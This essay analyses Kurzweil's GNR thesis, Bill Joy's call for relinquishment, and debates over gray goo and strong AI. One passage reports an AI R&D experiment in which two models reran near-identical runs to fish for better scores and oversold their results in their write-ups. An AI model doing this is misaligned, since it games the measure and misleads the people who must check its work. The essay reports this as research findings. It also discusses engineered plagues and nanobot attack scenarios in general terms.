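# Kurzweil's GNR thesis: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as three overlapping revolutions

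## Where the idea came from: Kurzweil, Joy and the three technologies

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) forecast three overlapping revolutions in the first half of the twenty-first century, in genetics (G), nanotechnology (N) and robotics (R). This forecast is the GNR thesis. He expected each revolution to remove the dangers of the one before and bring larger dangers of its own. He thought the robotics revolution would decide the outcome, because by robotics he meant artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence.

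The three letters were already well known when that book came out. Five years earlier the computer scientist Bill Joy had used them in a magazine essay to argue that people should leave some of these technologies undeveloped. Most of what Kurzweil wrote about danger in 2005 is an answer to Joy.

### The vocabulary

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand; by 2005 they were designing new ones on computers. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power that a dollar buys took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle of it, and about one year by 2005. He extends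 the idea to technology in general, arguing that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so he expects some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000 in this century. (Ten years at double speed, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460.) A "year of progress" is much harder to measure than the price of a calculation, because it depends on which inventions one counts.

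Kurzweil uses "strong AI" to mean artificial intelligence that reaches and then exceeds the human level. He places the Singularity some years later, in the mid-2040s, and describes it as a period in which people merge with their machines and human intelligence grows by a factor of billions. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used the word in 1993 for a runaway process that superhuman entities would set off. Kurzweil's version centers on the merger, and he insists that the civilization that follows will still be human.

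Two more terms come from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that builds products by placing molecules or atoms according to a program. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea in the 1980s, and in 2005 Kurzweil conceded that nobody had yet fully specified a design. A nanobot is a proposed robot about the size of a blood cell or smaller. A single nanobot would be useless, since the jobs people imagine for them call for trillions. Kurzweil had already argued in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that making nanobots one at a time would cost too much, so they would have to make each other.

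### From a hotel bar to *Wired*

Kurzweil and Joy met by chance in September 1998 in a hotel bar at Lake Tahoe, during George Gilder's technology conference Telecosm. Kurzweil, who had invented the first machine that reads print aloud to the blind, had just finished the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle, and Kurzweil wanted to continue the debate he and Searle had just had on stage about whether a machine could be conscious. Joy (2000) recalled in *Why the future doesn't need us* that he had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but now a man whose record he respected was calling them a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript.

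It included dangers that Kurzweil had once kept to himself. While writing an earlier book in the mid-1980s, he already feared that people with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment could turn bacteria and viruses into new diseases. He left the subject out, he later explained, to avoid giving anyone ideas, and critics then complained that he had ignored the pitfalls of technology. In the new book he tried to cover both the benefits and the dangers.

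A long quotation in it troubled Joy most. Its author imagined people handing more and more decisions to machines, because the machines decided better, until society depended on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. The reader learned only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still "saw some merit in the reasoning." He showed friends the passage, along with pages by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans facing superior robots to the marsupials of South America. Northern mammals eliminated nearly all of those marsupials within a few thousand years after the two continents joined. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, but Joy was still worried.

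Joy had meanwhile dismissed nanotechnology because physicists had persuaded him, some time after 1989, that it might not work, or at least not soon. Then in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits with single-molecule components had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. His own essay appeared in *Wired* in April 2000.

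### Joy's diagnosis

Joy based his case on a comparison with the nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons of the twentieth century. A nuclear bomb required raw materials that were effectively unobtainable and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale programs. Governments did most of this work in their own laboratories, for military purposes. Whatever the effect of treaties, the scarcity of materials and information and the scale of the programs limited who could build these weapons.

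Joy argued that GNR lacks those barriers. Knowledge alone is enough to use these technologies, and people can copy it freely, whereas somebody has to mine and refine uranium. Companies develop the technologies for profit because the same techniques could produce cures and cheap goods, so the work doesn't need a war or a secret program. Joy used the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for mass harm that individuals or small groups could cause without rare materials or large facilities. Preventing it would require restraint from everyone with the skill, not just a handful of governments.

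Self-replication then multiplies the harm. "A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, but one bot can become many. Later that year, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he used influenza to explain the difference to the editor Casey Walker. Once one person sneezes on another, the virus replicates on its own, whereas a bomb still needs somebody to set it off. The damage can therefore far outgrow the act that began it, whether that act was malicious or a mistake. Joy's essay had dwelt more on the power that would pass to "extreme individuals," but he told Walker that megalomaniacs worried him less than a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome nobody had foreseen. Such a venture is arguably harder to guard against, because the police would have no suspect to look for.

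He also doubted there would be a clear moment to stop, because each advance is small and sensible on its own. The Manhattan Project had ended in one large and difficult step, the test of a bomb, but the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal.

The argument fits genetics best, because pathogens already copy themselves and growing one takes modest equipment. The contrast with older weapons is less sharp than Joy made it, since smallpox copied itself too. The difference is that many more people might design something worse. The argument fits robotics least well, because Joy's reasoning about intelligent robots assumes computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and building those takes much more than knowledge. He expected industry to produce such computers in quantity, so he did not see this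 as an obstacle, but that part of his argument depends on the expectation being right.

### A fear for each letter

Joy's main fear about genetics was an engineered plague. He called it a White Plague, after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by his family's murder, releases a disease that kills widely but selectively. He thought a military program, a laboratory accident or a terrorist could produce one. He also worried about modified crops and about humanity dividing itself into unequal species, but he described his main concern as narrower. He didn't say when such a plague might come. Genetic engineering was already in commercial use, and more than half the world's soybeans carried genes from other forms of life.

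Joy feared that nanotechnology could lead to gray goo, Drexler's scenario in which tiny replicators outcompete living things and consume the biosphere. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start it. He also expected deliberate uses, since an attacker could build the devices to strike only one region or one genetically distinct group and so would not have to be suicidal. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years," or by about 2020.

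Joy feared that robotics could produce a new species that would displace us. He thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030, and that from there it was "only a small step" to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. Kurzweil's more cheerful version, in which people download their minds into machines and live almost forever, did not reassure Joy, because he doubted that the result would be human in any sense we understand.

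Both dates depend on expected progress in electronics. Until 1999 Joy had expected the growth of computing power to reach physical limits around 2010. He now believed that molecular circuits would sustain it for another thirty years, and doubling every eighteen months over that time gives his factor of a million. This was a reasonable estimate for hardware, but it leaves open whether anyone would know how to program an intelligence. Joy admitted that he had never felt he was designing one in his own work. The inference to assemblers is even weaker, because a circuit made of molecular parts is still far from a machine that builds things out of molecules.

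Kurzweil's timetable was close to Joy's. In 2005 he put full molecular manufacturing at around 2025 and strong AI at around 2029. The two men largely agreed on what was possible. Kurzweil recalled that organizers cast him as the optimist at their joint appearances, but he often spent most of his time defending Joy's claim that the dangers were feasible. They disagreed about Joy's proposed remedy, which was to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

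Other readers doubted the dangers themselves. Joy had cited a 32-amino-acid peptide that catalyzes its own synthesis as a hint that self-replication might be more widespread in nature than people had thought, and so harder to control. The Register's news report on the essay, *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, called such discoveries a "quantum leap" away from machines that replicate, and pointed to the relative failure of artificial intelligence up to then. The objection to the peptide is sound, since chemistry that copies one molecule in a flask shows little about a robot that gathers its own raw materials. But it does not address the fear of an engineered plague, because pathogens already replicate.

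### Who coined "GNR"

In his 2005 account, Kurzweil wrote that Joy was alarmed by "three emerging technologies I had presented in the book," and named them as genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. This describes the 1999 book fairly. In its chapter on bodies, Kurzweil goes from genetic engineering and its limits to nanobots, and then asks what would happen if they failed to stop copying themselves. In the epilogue, under "Failure Modes," he lists five ways a technological species might destroy itself: nuclear war, runaway nanobots, larger robots that copy themselves, software viruses, and engineered biological viruses. Joy's three dangers are all on this list, but in these passages Kurzweil neither singles them out as a group nor uses the abbreviation GNR.

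The abbreviation GNR appears in Joy's essay, in the paragraph after the one on NBC weapons. It looks like a deliberate counterpart to NBC, much as his "KMD," for knowledge-enabled mass destruction, is a counterpart to WMD. The Register repeated it in its report. The best evidence that the label was Joy's comes from Kurzweil. His reply to Joy that October, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), describes the dangers of the three fields, "which he [Joy] aggregates under the label 'GNR.'" The version that Kurzweil's website carried from April 2001 has the same wording. By 2003 Kurzweil was using the abbreviation himself, in a piece for the magazine *CIO*, an extract of which survives as The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003). In 2005 he made it a chapter title.

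So Joy most probably coined the label, for dangers he had largely read about in Kurzweil's manuscript. It is still unclear whether either of them, or someone else, had used it earlier in conversation or in a less well-known text.

### The same letters, two meanings

Joy grouped the three technologies because their products can copy themselves. He could have found this idea, too, in the 1999 book, where every failure mode Kurzweil lists except nuclear war is some kind of replicator. Kurzweil wrote of the robots that "any self-replicating robot will do."

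Joy thought the three fields dangerous because of self-replication, but by 2005 Kurzweil was grouping them by their use of information. He treats the human genome as a program of about 800 million bytes, or between 30 and 100 million once the repetitions are compressed, and biotechnology as the work of rewriting it. An assembler would turn a design file into an object for little more than the price of the raw material, so nearly all the value of a product would lie in the file. Robotics is the engineering of intelligence itself. Kurzweil expects all three fields to move fast because his law of accelerating returns applies to information technologies, and he expects any field that becomes one to improve at the exponential pace of computing.

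The two ideas overlap. Joy told Walker that these were "information-based technologies," and that as genetics and nanotechnology became computational, the barrier to entry would fall and eventually disappear. Kurzweil never denied that replicators were dangerous.

Joy and Kurzweil differ substantially over the letter R. Joy was concerned with robots that have bodies and make more robots. Kurzweil wrote that although the letter stands for robotics, "the real issue involved here is strong AI." He noted that people usually stress robots because they assume an intelligence needs a physical presence to affect the world. He disagreed, arguing that a sufficiently capable intelligence would find ways to act and could make itself a body. Joy's test was self-replication, so a brilliant program that never copied itself would hardly count as a GNR danger by his standard, but Kurzweil would consider it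 the greatest of them. Joy also treated the three technologies as dangers of the same kind, whereas Kurzweil could rank them by how much intelligence each brings to bear and expect the later ones to master the earlier.

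## Kurzweil's case: three revolutions, with AI the decisive one

Kurzweil starts from the premise that genetics, nanotechnology and strong AI are information technologies and should therefore improve at the pace of computing. He expects other industries to follow, writing that "all technologies will essentially become information technologies, including energy."

A field based on information can still have slow parts. Computers search a genome faster every year, but a patient takes about as long as ever to recover from an operation. The exponential pace carries over more fully when more of the work is computation, and that share differs a good deal between writing software and testing a drug.

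Kurzweil calls the revolutions overlapping because he expected them to run partly at the same time. Biotechnology would peak in the 2010s, full nanotechnology would arrive about a decade later, and strong AI would follow a few years after that. The revolutions also share tools. By 2005, two chemists at New York University, Nadrian Seeman and William Sherman, had built a walking device from DNA with legs ten nanometers long, and drug companies were using pattern-recognition software to look for new medicines. Each revolution also continues where the previous one reaches its limits.

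### Genetics: rewriting the program

Kurzweil puts the human genome at 800 million bytes. DNA has a four-letter alphabet, so each letter carries two bits, and three billion letters make 750 million bytes, which he rounds up. He points out that the compressed genome is about the size of an ordinary software program.

That makes the genome sound more manageable than it is, because a program's length is a poor guide to how hard its behavior is to predict. The letters specify chains of amino acids, which fold into proteins, and a protein's shape determines what it does. Kurzweil acknowledged that nobody could yet simulate the folding, though he expected supercomputers due around 2005 to have the capacity.

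He describes several ways to change the program in a living adult. RNA interference switches a gene off without changing the gene itself. A cell makes a protein by copying the gene into messenger RNA, which the cell's protein-building machinery reads, and a short matching strand of RNA can block that messenger RNA. (Kurzweil mistakenly calls these strands DNA.) Gene therapy adds new DNA, usually inside a virus whose own genes researchers have removed. He acknowledges that the virus can carry only a limited length of DNA, that the immune system may attack it, and that researchers had little control over where in the genome the new DNA ended up.

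He also expected doctors to regrow tissue. A skin cell and a heart cell contain the same genes but differ in which are active, so the right chemical signals should turn one into the other. Researchers had already converted liver cells into pancreas cells. Kurzweil imagined that repeated infusions of young cells could gradually give an eighty-year-old the heart he had at twenty-five, without surgery.

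Kurzweil was interested in adults like himself, the "designer baby boomers." He thought designer babies would hardly matter in this century, because the technology was ten to twenty years away and the children would need another twenty to grow up, by which time the Singularity would be close. He relied on the Cambridge researcher Aubrey de Grey for his ideas about aging. De Grey divided aging into seven kinds of damage and proposed a repair for each. He expected rejuvenated mice within ten years and human treatments five to ten years later. The best result Kurzweil could cite was a roundworm whose life researchers had lengthened sixfold by altering genes that control its insulin and sex hormones. This shows that genes influence lifespan, but the worm normally lives for a few weeks, and a change that helps it may do much less for humans, who already live for eighty years.

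Even if the genetics revolution succeeded completely, people would still have bodies made of protein. Hans Moravec calls such people "second-class robots," a phrase Kurzweil adopts. Evolution builds only with what can fold up from a string of amino acids, which rules out most strong and fast materials. Kurzweil's example of an engineered alternative is the respirocyte, a robotic red blood cell designed by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas, which would let a runner sprint for fifteen minutes without taking a breath. The comparison is generous to the respirocyte, which exists only as a design and has never had to work inside a body as real blood cells do.

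### Nanotechnology: how an assembler would work

Drexler's assembler combines two older ideas. In the early 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann described a self-reproducing machine consisting of a computer and a constructor that follows the computer's program. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics do not forbid building things atom by atom. Drexler proposed a von Neumann machine whose parts are atoms and fragments of molecules.

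A central computer would send the same commands simultaneously to trillions of tiny robots, each carrying a simple computer. Drexler sketched a mechanical one, with molecular "locks" in place of transistors, each occupying sixteen cubic nanometers and switching ten billion times a second. The commands might travel as electrical signals or as vibrations. A small local memory would block commands that did not apply to a given robot, so robots that received the same commands could still build different parts. Cells similarly carry every gene but use only some. This arrangement, called the broadcast architecture, is also a safety design. No robot would hold the full instructions for copying itself, so switching off the central computer would stop the copying.

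Each robot would have a single arm, and the chemistry would happen at its tip. In one proposal, the tip pulls a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, leaving a carbon atom free to bond. A tip carrying carbon then adds it to the surface at that spot. Stray molecules would ruin this process, so Drexler proposed doing it in a near vacuum, behind walls of diamond-like material that the assembler could make for itself. Energy could come from electricity or from fuel mixed into the raw material. Drexler estimated that the process might produce more energy than it used.

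A factory of this kind would start with a few robots that build more robots. If their number doubled each round, sixty rounds would turn one robot into about 10^18, the largest number Kurzweil mentions. Because the factory makes its own machinery, the machinery costs as little as its other products, which is why Drexler could estimate manufacturing costs at ten to fifty cents per kilogram for clothing and supercomputers alike. His estimate covers materials and energy but not the cost of developing the technology.

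The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a molecular assembler could not work. He said that controlling a reaction would take several fingers, which would be too fat to fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to them. Kurzweil answered that Drexler's design has one arm and relies on reactions at the tip instead of gripping. He added that if Smalley were right, life would be impossible, because the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is a programmable molecular assembler. When Drexler pressed him in 2003, Smalley accepted the example of the ribosome but said such chemistry needs water and so can make little beyond the materials of living things. Kurzweil countered by citing Alexander Klibanov of MIT, who showed in 1984 that enzymes can work without water.

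Kurzweil had the stronger argument about fingers and water. He still inferred too much from the ribosome, which joins twenty kinds of ready-made unit into a chain that then folds by itself. An assembler would have to put billions of fragments in their correct places in a rigid solid, with very few mistakes. By 2005 researchers had built molecular motors and a nanotube conveyor belt for indium particles, and had moved single atoms with microscopes. But no one had combined such parts into a machine that manufactured anything.

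He based his date of about 2025 partly on how fast the smallest features in technology were shrinking, which was by a factor of about four per decade in each dimension. At that rate, features of 100 nanometers would measure 25 after ten years and about 6 after twenty. A cube of diamond about 6 nanometers wide still contains some 43,000 atoms. Reaching the distance between neighboring carbon atoms would take roughly another 27 years at the same rate.

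Even then the trend would not produce an assembler. Chip factories make small features by depositing and etching material across whole surfaces at once, without choosing which atom bonds to which. The ability to place single atoms came instead from the scanning probe microscope, which IBM developed in 1981, when chip features were still more than a thousand nanometers wide. The microscope lacks speed and a wide enough range of reactions, and a curve of shrinking feature sizes measures neither.

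Kurzweil promised enormous benefits. Nanobots in the bloodstream would kill pathogens, clear out debris and repair DNA. A tiny computer might eventually replace the cell nucleus and block the copying of genes from a virus or a tumor. Cheap solar panels would need to capture only 0.03 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth to supply the thirty trillion watts he expected the world to use in 2030.

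### Strong AI, and which comes first

Kurzweil thought strong AI required hardware as powerful as the brain and an understanding of how the brain works. He projected that the hardware would be available at a reasonable price by 2018, and he expected the understanding by the late 2020s. Engineers would add what they learned from the brain to existing methods such as neural networks. His test of success was Alan Turing's, which a machine passes if a judge conversing by text cannot tell it from a person. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, for charity, that a machine would pass by 2029.

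Kurzweil thought a machine that reached the human level would soon surpass it. A computer can copy everything it has learned to another computer, which a person who has learned French cannot do for a friend. Kurzweil had seen this in his business, where his team trained one set of computers to recognize speech and hundreds of thousands of customers loaded the result. Machines can also pool their computing power and remember billions of facts exactly. He expected a single machine to reach the best human standard in every field, whereas one person masters composition and another transistor design.

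Copying, pooling and exact memory come with being software, so they are hard to dispute. Peak skill in every field is an empirical claim, and results from 2026 suggest it may arrive unevenly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. The two models in the title lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the group's standard for an employee. This doesn't refute Kurzweil's argument, which applies only once a machine matches the whole range of human ability, but it does mean that a machine can be superb at some things well before then.

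Kurzweil called the question of whether AI or nanotechnology would come first a chicken-and-egg problem. A superhuman AI could solve the remaining design problems of the molecular assembler. Nanotechnology could supply the computers that strong AI needs, and nanobots in the brain's capillaries could scan it from the inside and show engineers how it works. Kurzweil accepted both arguments and concluded that the two fields would help each other, with nanotechnology arriving around 2025 and strong AI around 2029. If strong AI depended on those brain scans, engineers would have only about four years to build the scanners, map a brain and turn the map into a working design. However, Kurzweil also allowed for methods not based on the brain.

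### A slower intelligence explosion

Kurzweil thinks the usual account of runaway AI is right except for its timing. In that account, a machine that reaches the human level studies its own design and improves it, the improved machine does the same more quickly, and superintelligence follows almost at once.

If a hundred people from a shopping mall were asked to improve human intelligence, Kurzweil suggests, they would probably have trouble building a simple computer, and thinking faster would not immediately help them. A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training could improve an existing design. He therefore expects the acceleration to start when machines can do the work of a hundred such specialists, then a thousand, then a million, all working faster than people do. A machine that passes the Turing test in 2029 would only be at the level of the shoppers. He sees the 2030s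 as a period of consolidation, in which machines master one specialty after another, and puts the Singularity in the mid-2040s.

The "billions" in his definition of the Singularity come largely from hardware. If a computer matches one brain in 2018 and the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every year, that power will have doubled 27 times by 2045, a factor of about 134 million. Kurzweil also expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, which takes the figure into the billions. The calculation measures only computing power, and intelligence may not grow in proportion to it.

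The engineers in his thought experiment now have a rough counterpart in an Epoch AI experiment, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access to each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model had to invent a method for the later stages of training an AI that beat a strong existing one. The standard for comparison was a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

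On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by borrowing from older work. Its method also slowed training, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5 made no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to raise their scores by luck, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," and both oversold their results in their write-ups. Having the idea was evidently only part of the difficulty, since two newer models that had probably seen the technique in their training data still fell short of it, as did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the paper.

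This was one task, and Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got a much better result from AI agents assigned to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of other models. Across ten such faults, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

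One explanation is that AI does well on tasks where it can check its own success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote in their trials. An earlier article in the same newsletter, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, makes the same distinction. But the Epoch task also had a score to aim at. The human competition probably matters as much, because the 28 researchers had at most eight hours each, whereas Sol and Fable 5 were competing against a finished method that had already been shown to work.

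So self-improvement looks plausible for small, measurable gains but unproven for new ideas. This may change quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organization METR add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. For now, the inflated write-ups also limit the pace of self-improvement, because if people have to check every result, AI can improve itself no faster than they can check.

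### From "more intelligent" to "decisive"

Kurzweil's case for robotics as the decisive revolution also depends on his claims that a more intelligent process will always outcompete a less intelligent one, and that a sufficiently advanced intelligence can "anticipate and overcome any obstacles that stand in its path." The first claim is too broad as stated, because people are much more intelligent than bacteria and have not displaced them. Kurzweil himself ends the chapter with a joke in which a bacterium two billion years ago foresees large animals and adds that there will still be bacteria around. The second claim is close to circular, because if an obstacle held, he could reply that the intelligence was not advanced enough. It is more useful to ask how quickly particular obstacles can be overcome.

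Kapoor and colleagues argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than how fast AI improves. They consider AI transformative, and two of them had already compared it with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. But they reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome these limits, calling it technological determinism. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and because an untested drug may hurt people.

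Kurzweil's own chapter supports them on this. United Therapeutics, a company he helped direct, had a gene therapy that reversed a fatal lung disease in animals, but it needed the Canadian government's permission before it could begin human tests in 2005. Pfizer was spending a billion dollars to test a single heart drug. Greater intelligence might have helped choose better treatments to test, but researchers would still have had to give them to patients and wait for the results.

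His best reply is that intelligence can also work on shortening the wait. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, since they want to know whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change. But regulators would presumably want simulations compared with real patients before relying on them, and those comparisons also take years.

None of this shows that intelligence would fail to prevail in the end, so Kurzweil could accept it and move his dates. It is a stronger objection to his claim that the three revolutions advance roughly in step, because a new drug has to be tested in patients and approved by regulators, and a new kind of factory has to be built, while a better AI model can reach millions of users on the day of its release.

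## The dangers, and the dispute over giving technologies up

Kurzweil argues that each later technology would provide a defense against the dangers of the one before. He had feared engineered viruses since the 1980s, but expected that danger to pass in the 2020s, when nanobots would be able to destroy any virus. Self-replicating nanobots would then pose a greater threat, because they would be stronger, faster and more intelligent than anything made of protein. Strong AI would defend against those nanobots, but he had no further technology to defend against hostile strong AI.

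By Kurzweil's own dates, the remedy for the first link comes about forty years after it. In the meantime he counted on faster medicine, and he was encouraged by the response to the SARS outbreak of 2003. Scientists sequenced the virus within 31 days, compared with fifteen years for HIV, and health workers contained it with a new test, quarantine and face masks. But SARS did not spread easily through the air, and most patients survived. Kurzweil feared a virus that spreads easily, stays hidden for weeks and kills nearly everyone it infects. Smallpox comes close, and a war game at Johns Hopkins University produced an estimate that releasing the ordinary form in three American cities could kill a million people.

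Kurzweil can use this chain to argue against stopping halfway, since people who gave up nanotechnology would still face engineered viruses and would have lost the best defense against them. His opponents can use it to argue that continuing to strong AI would replace dangers that have a remedy with one that has none. Which argument is stronger depends mainly on how likely strong AI is to be hostile. Kurzweil offered no estimate of that, though Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through."

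### How fast could gray goo spread?

Kurzweil calculated how long runaway nanobots would need to consume all life. He assumed 10^45 carbon atoms in living matter and 10^6 in each nanobot, so consuming it all would produce 10^39 nanobots. That takes about 130 doublings. He allowed 100 seconds for each, the minimum copying time that Freitas (2000) estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. The total is 13,000 seconds, or about 3.6 hours.

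Kurzweil's first number, for the carbon atoms in living things, is much too high. He started from a geochemist's figure for all the organic carbon on Earth, most of which lies in sedimentary rock, and counted all of it as alive. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* later used the same total and assigned some 450 billion tonnes of it to plants. The total is equivalent to roughly 3 × 10^40 atoms, about 30,000 times fewer than Kurzweil assumed. The nanobots would still need 114 doublings and would finish less than half an hour sooner. As Kurzweil noted, the calculated time hardly depends on the exact figures.

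Distance slows the process much more. Nanobots are too small to travel quickly, so Kurzweil expected an outbreak from one place to take weeks to circle the globe. Freitas assumed that they would drift at the speed of the wind and calculated about 30 days. An attacker could avoid the delay by spreading the nanobots first. In Kurzweil's version, they disperse for several weeks while using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. Based on the 2018 figure for living carbon, that is about half a kilogram across the planet. The nanobots then all multiply where they are, and fifty doublings, or about 83 minutes, would complete the destruction.

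Kurzweil's calculation leaves out heat, a physical limit that Freitas identified. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as nanobots releases energy, which Freitas assumed to be 100 megajoules per kilogram of nanobots. The last doubling releases the most heat, because it converts as much material as all the earlier ones together. For the Earth to shed that heat in 100 seconds, its surface would have to be hotter than 1,700°C. Wood can catch fire at about 230°C, so the nanobots would burn the material they needed to build more of themselves. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, roughly the level Freitas thought climate scientists would notice at once, they would need about 20 months. He assumed twice as much living carbon as the 2018 estimate, and the time is proportional to the amount, so ten months is a better figure.

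This limit depends on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler thought a thousandth of that might be possible in theory, in which case the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the water the nanobots work in. Freitas replied that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient.

Freitas also proposed defenses, including infrared satellites to look for hot spots and, eventually, 10^21 microscopic monitors that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. The programmer Hal Finney objected that Freitas had assumed very advanced defenders but attackers less efficient than green plants. By the time anyone could build the defense, Finney wrote, gray goo could have destroyed the world ten times over. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed the objection in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. It applies more to the monitors than to the satellites, which need no nanotechnology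 but can only detect gray goo.

Heat would not reveal every attack, either. Freitas describes "gray dust," airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide from the air. They would block one percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two, leaving about three and a half hours to respond. He proposes dropping 88,000 tonnes of net-carrying nanobots from a million sites. These nanobots would have to be built and positioned beforehand.

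### From accident to sabotage

Freitas thought the laboratory accident that Joy feared was highly unlikely, because a machine able to eat every kind of living matter would take a long and deliberate effort to design. Drexler took a similar view in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he published in June 2004 with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. According to the abstract, which Boing Boing (2004) reprinted, a nanotechnology factory needs no ability to move about, use natural resources or mutate, and "self-replication is unnecessary." University of Toronto Magazine reported that they also considered chemicals in nature too varied for one replicator to feed on everything. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) added that factories without replicators would be simpler and more efficient, and that the scare had distracted people from serious questions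 such as strategic competition.

If they are right, a careful manufacturer has no reason to build the dangerous kind of machine. Kurzweil accepted this but thought that armies would want self-replicating nanobots, as would anyone sending probes to other stars. He also expected that defending against rogue nanobots would eventually require self-replicating ones, because a fixed number of defenders would lose to an enemy that multiplies. Freitas disagreed, arguing that factories positioned in advance could make enough non-replicating defenders.

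Kurzweil also examined the safeguards in the broadcast architecture. Each replicator would erase the central computer's copying codes after use to keep an accident from spreading far, but a saboteur could remove that step. Designers could give each machine too little memory to hold all the codes, but the saboteur could add more. Encrypting the codes and making them expire would help for a time, but Kurzweil pointed out how easily people had broken the copy protection on music files. He concluded that every such protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication, so defenders have to keep improving them.

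### Joy's remedy

Joy considered and rejected defensive shields. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that hunt dangerous replicators. Joy answered that nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere itself. He thought shields against engineered diseases and robots would also come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

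Kurzweil includes the point about autoimmunity in one of the imaginary conversations that end his chapters. Charles Darwin remarks that defensive nanobots seeded all over the world look just like the first phase of the hidden attack, and that a hacker could make them start copying themselves. The character Ray replies, "yes, well, we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" His more serious answer is that people also get autoimmune diseases, but would still die within weeks without an immune system. But a fault in a planetary immune system could affect everybody at once, not just one person.

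Having ruled out shields, Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice. He argued that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." He knew this went against a basic value of science, but he thought the risk of extinction justified reexamining that value.

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had concluded that these weapons took enormous effort to create but were then easy for others to copy, so it was safer not to create them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the principle to other states. Joy wanted a similar but much larger verification system for GNR. Inspectors would have to work in cyberspace as well as in laboratories, and companies would need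 new protections for their trade secrets before they agreed to inspections. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for it.

He foresaw the main difficulty, that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that instruments can measure, but a laboratory developing a vaccine may look much like one developing a weapon. His precedent, the biological weapons treaty, is also weaker than he made it sound. The treaty has never had an inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after signing it. It also bans only work on weapons, leaving biologists free to study dangerous microbes for peaceful reasons. Although it is a good example of giving up particular uses of a science, it offers little support for limiting the pursuit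 of knowledge.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agreed that some relinquishment was necessary but disputed how much. The environmentalist Bill McKibben thought humanity already had enough technology and should stop there. Kurzweil answered that millions of people still suffered from diseases and poverty that further progress could relieve. He thought giving up a single field such as nanotechnology would not work either, because the field is the result of thousands of unrelated projects making things smaller. For support he quoted another passage by Kaczynski, who argued that nobody can keep the good parts of modern technology and discard the bad.

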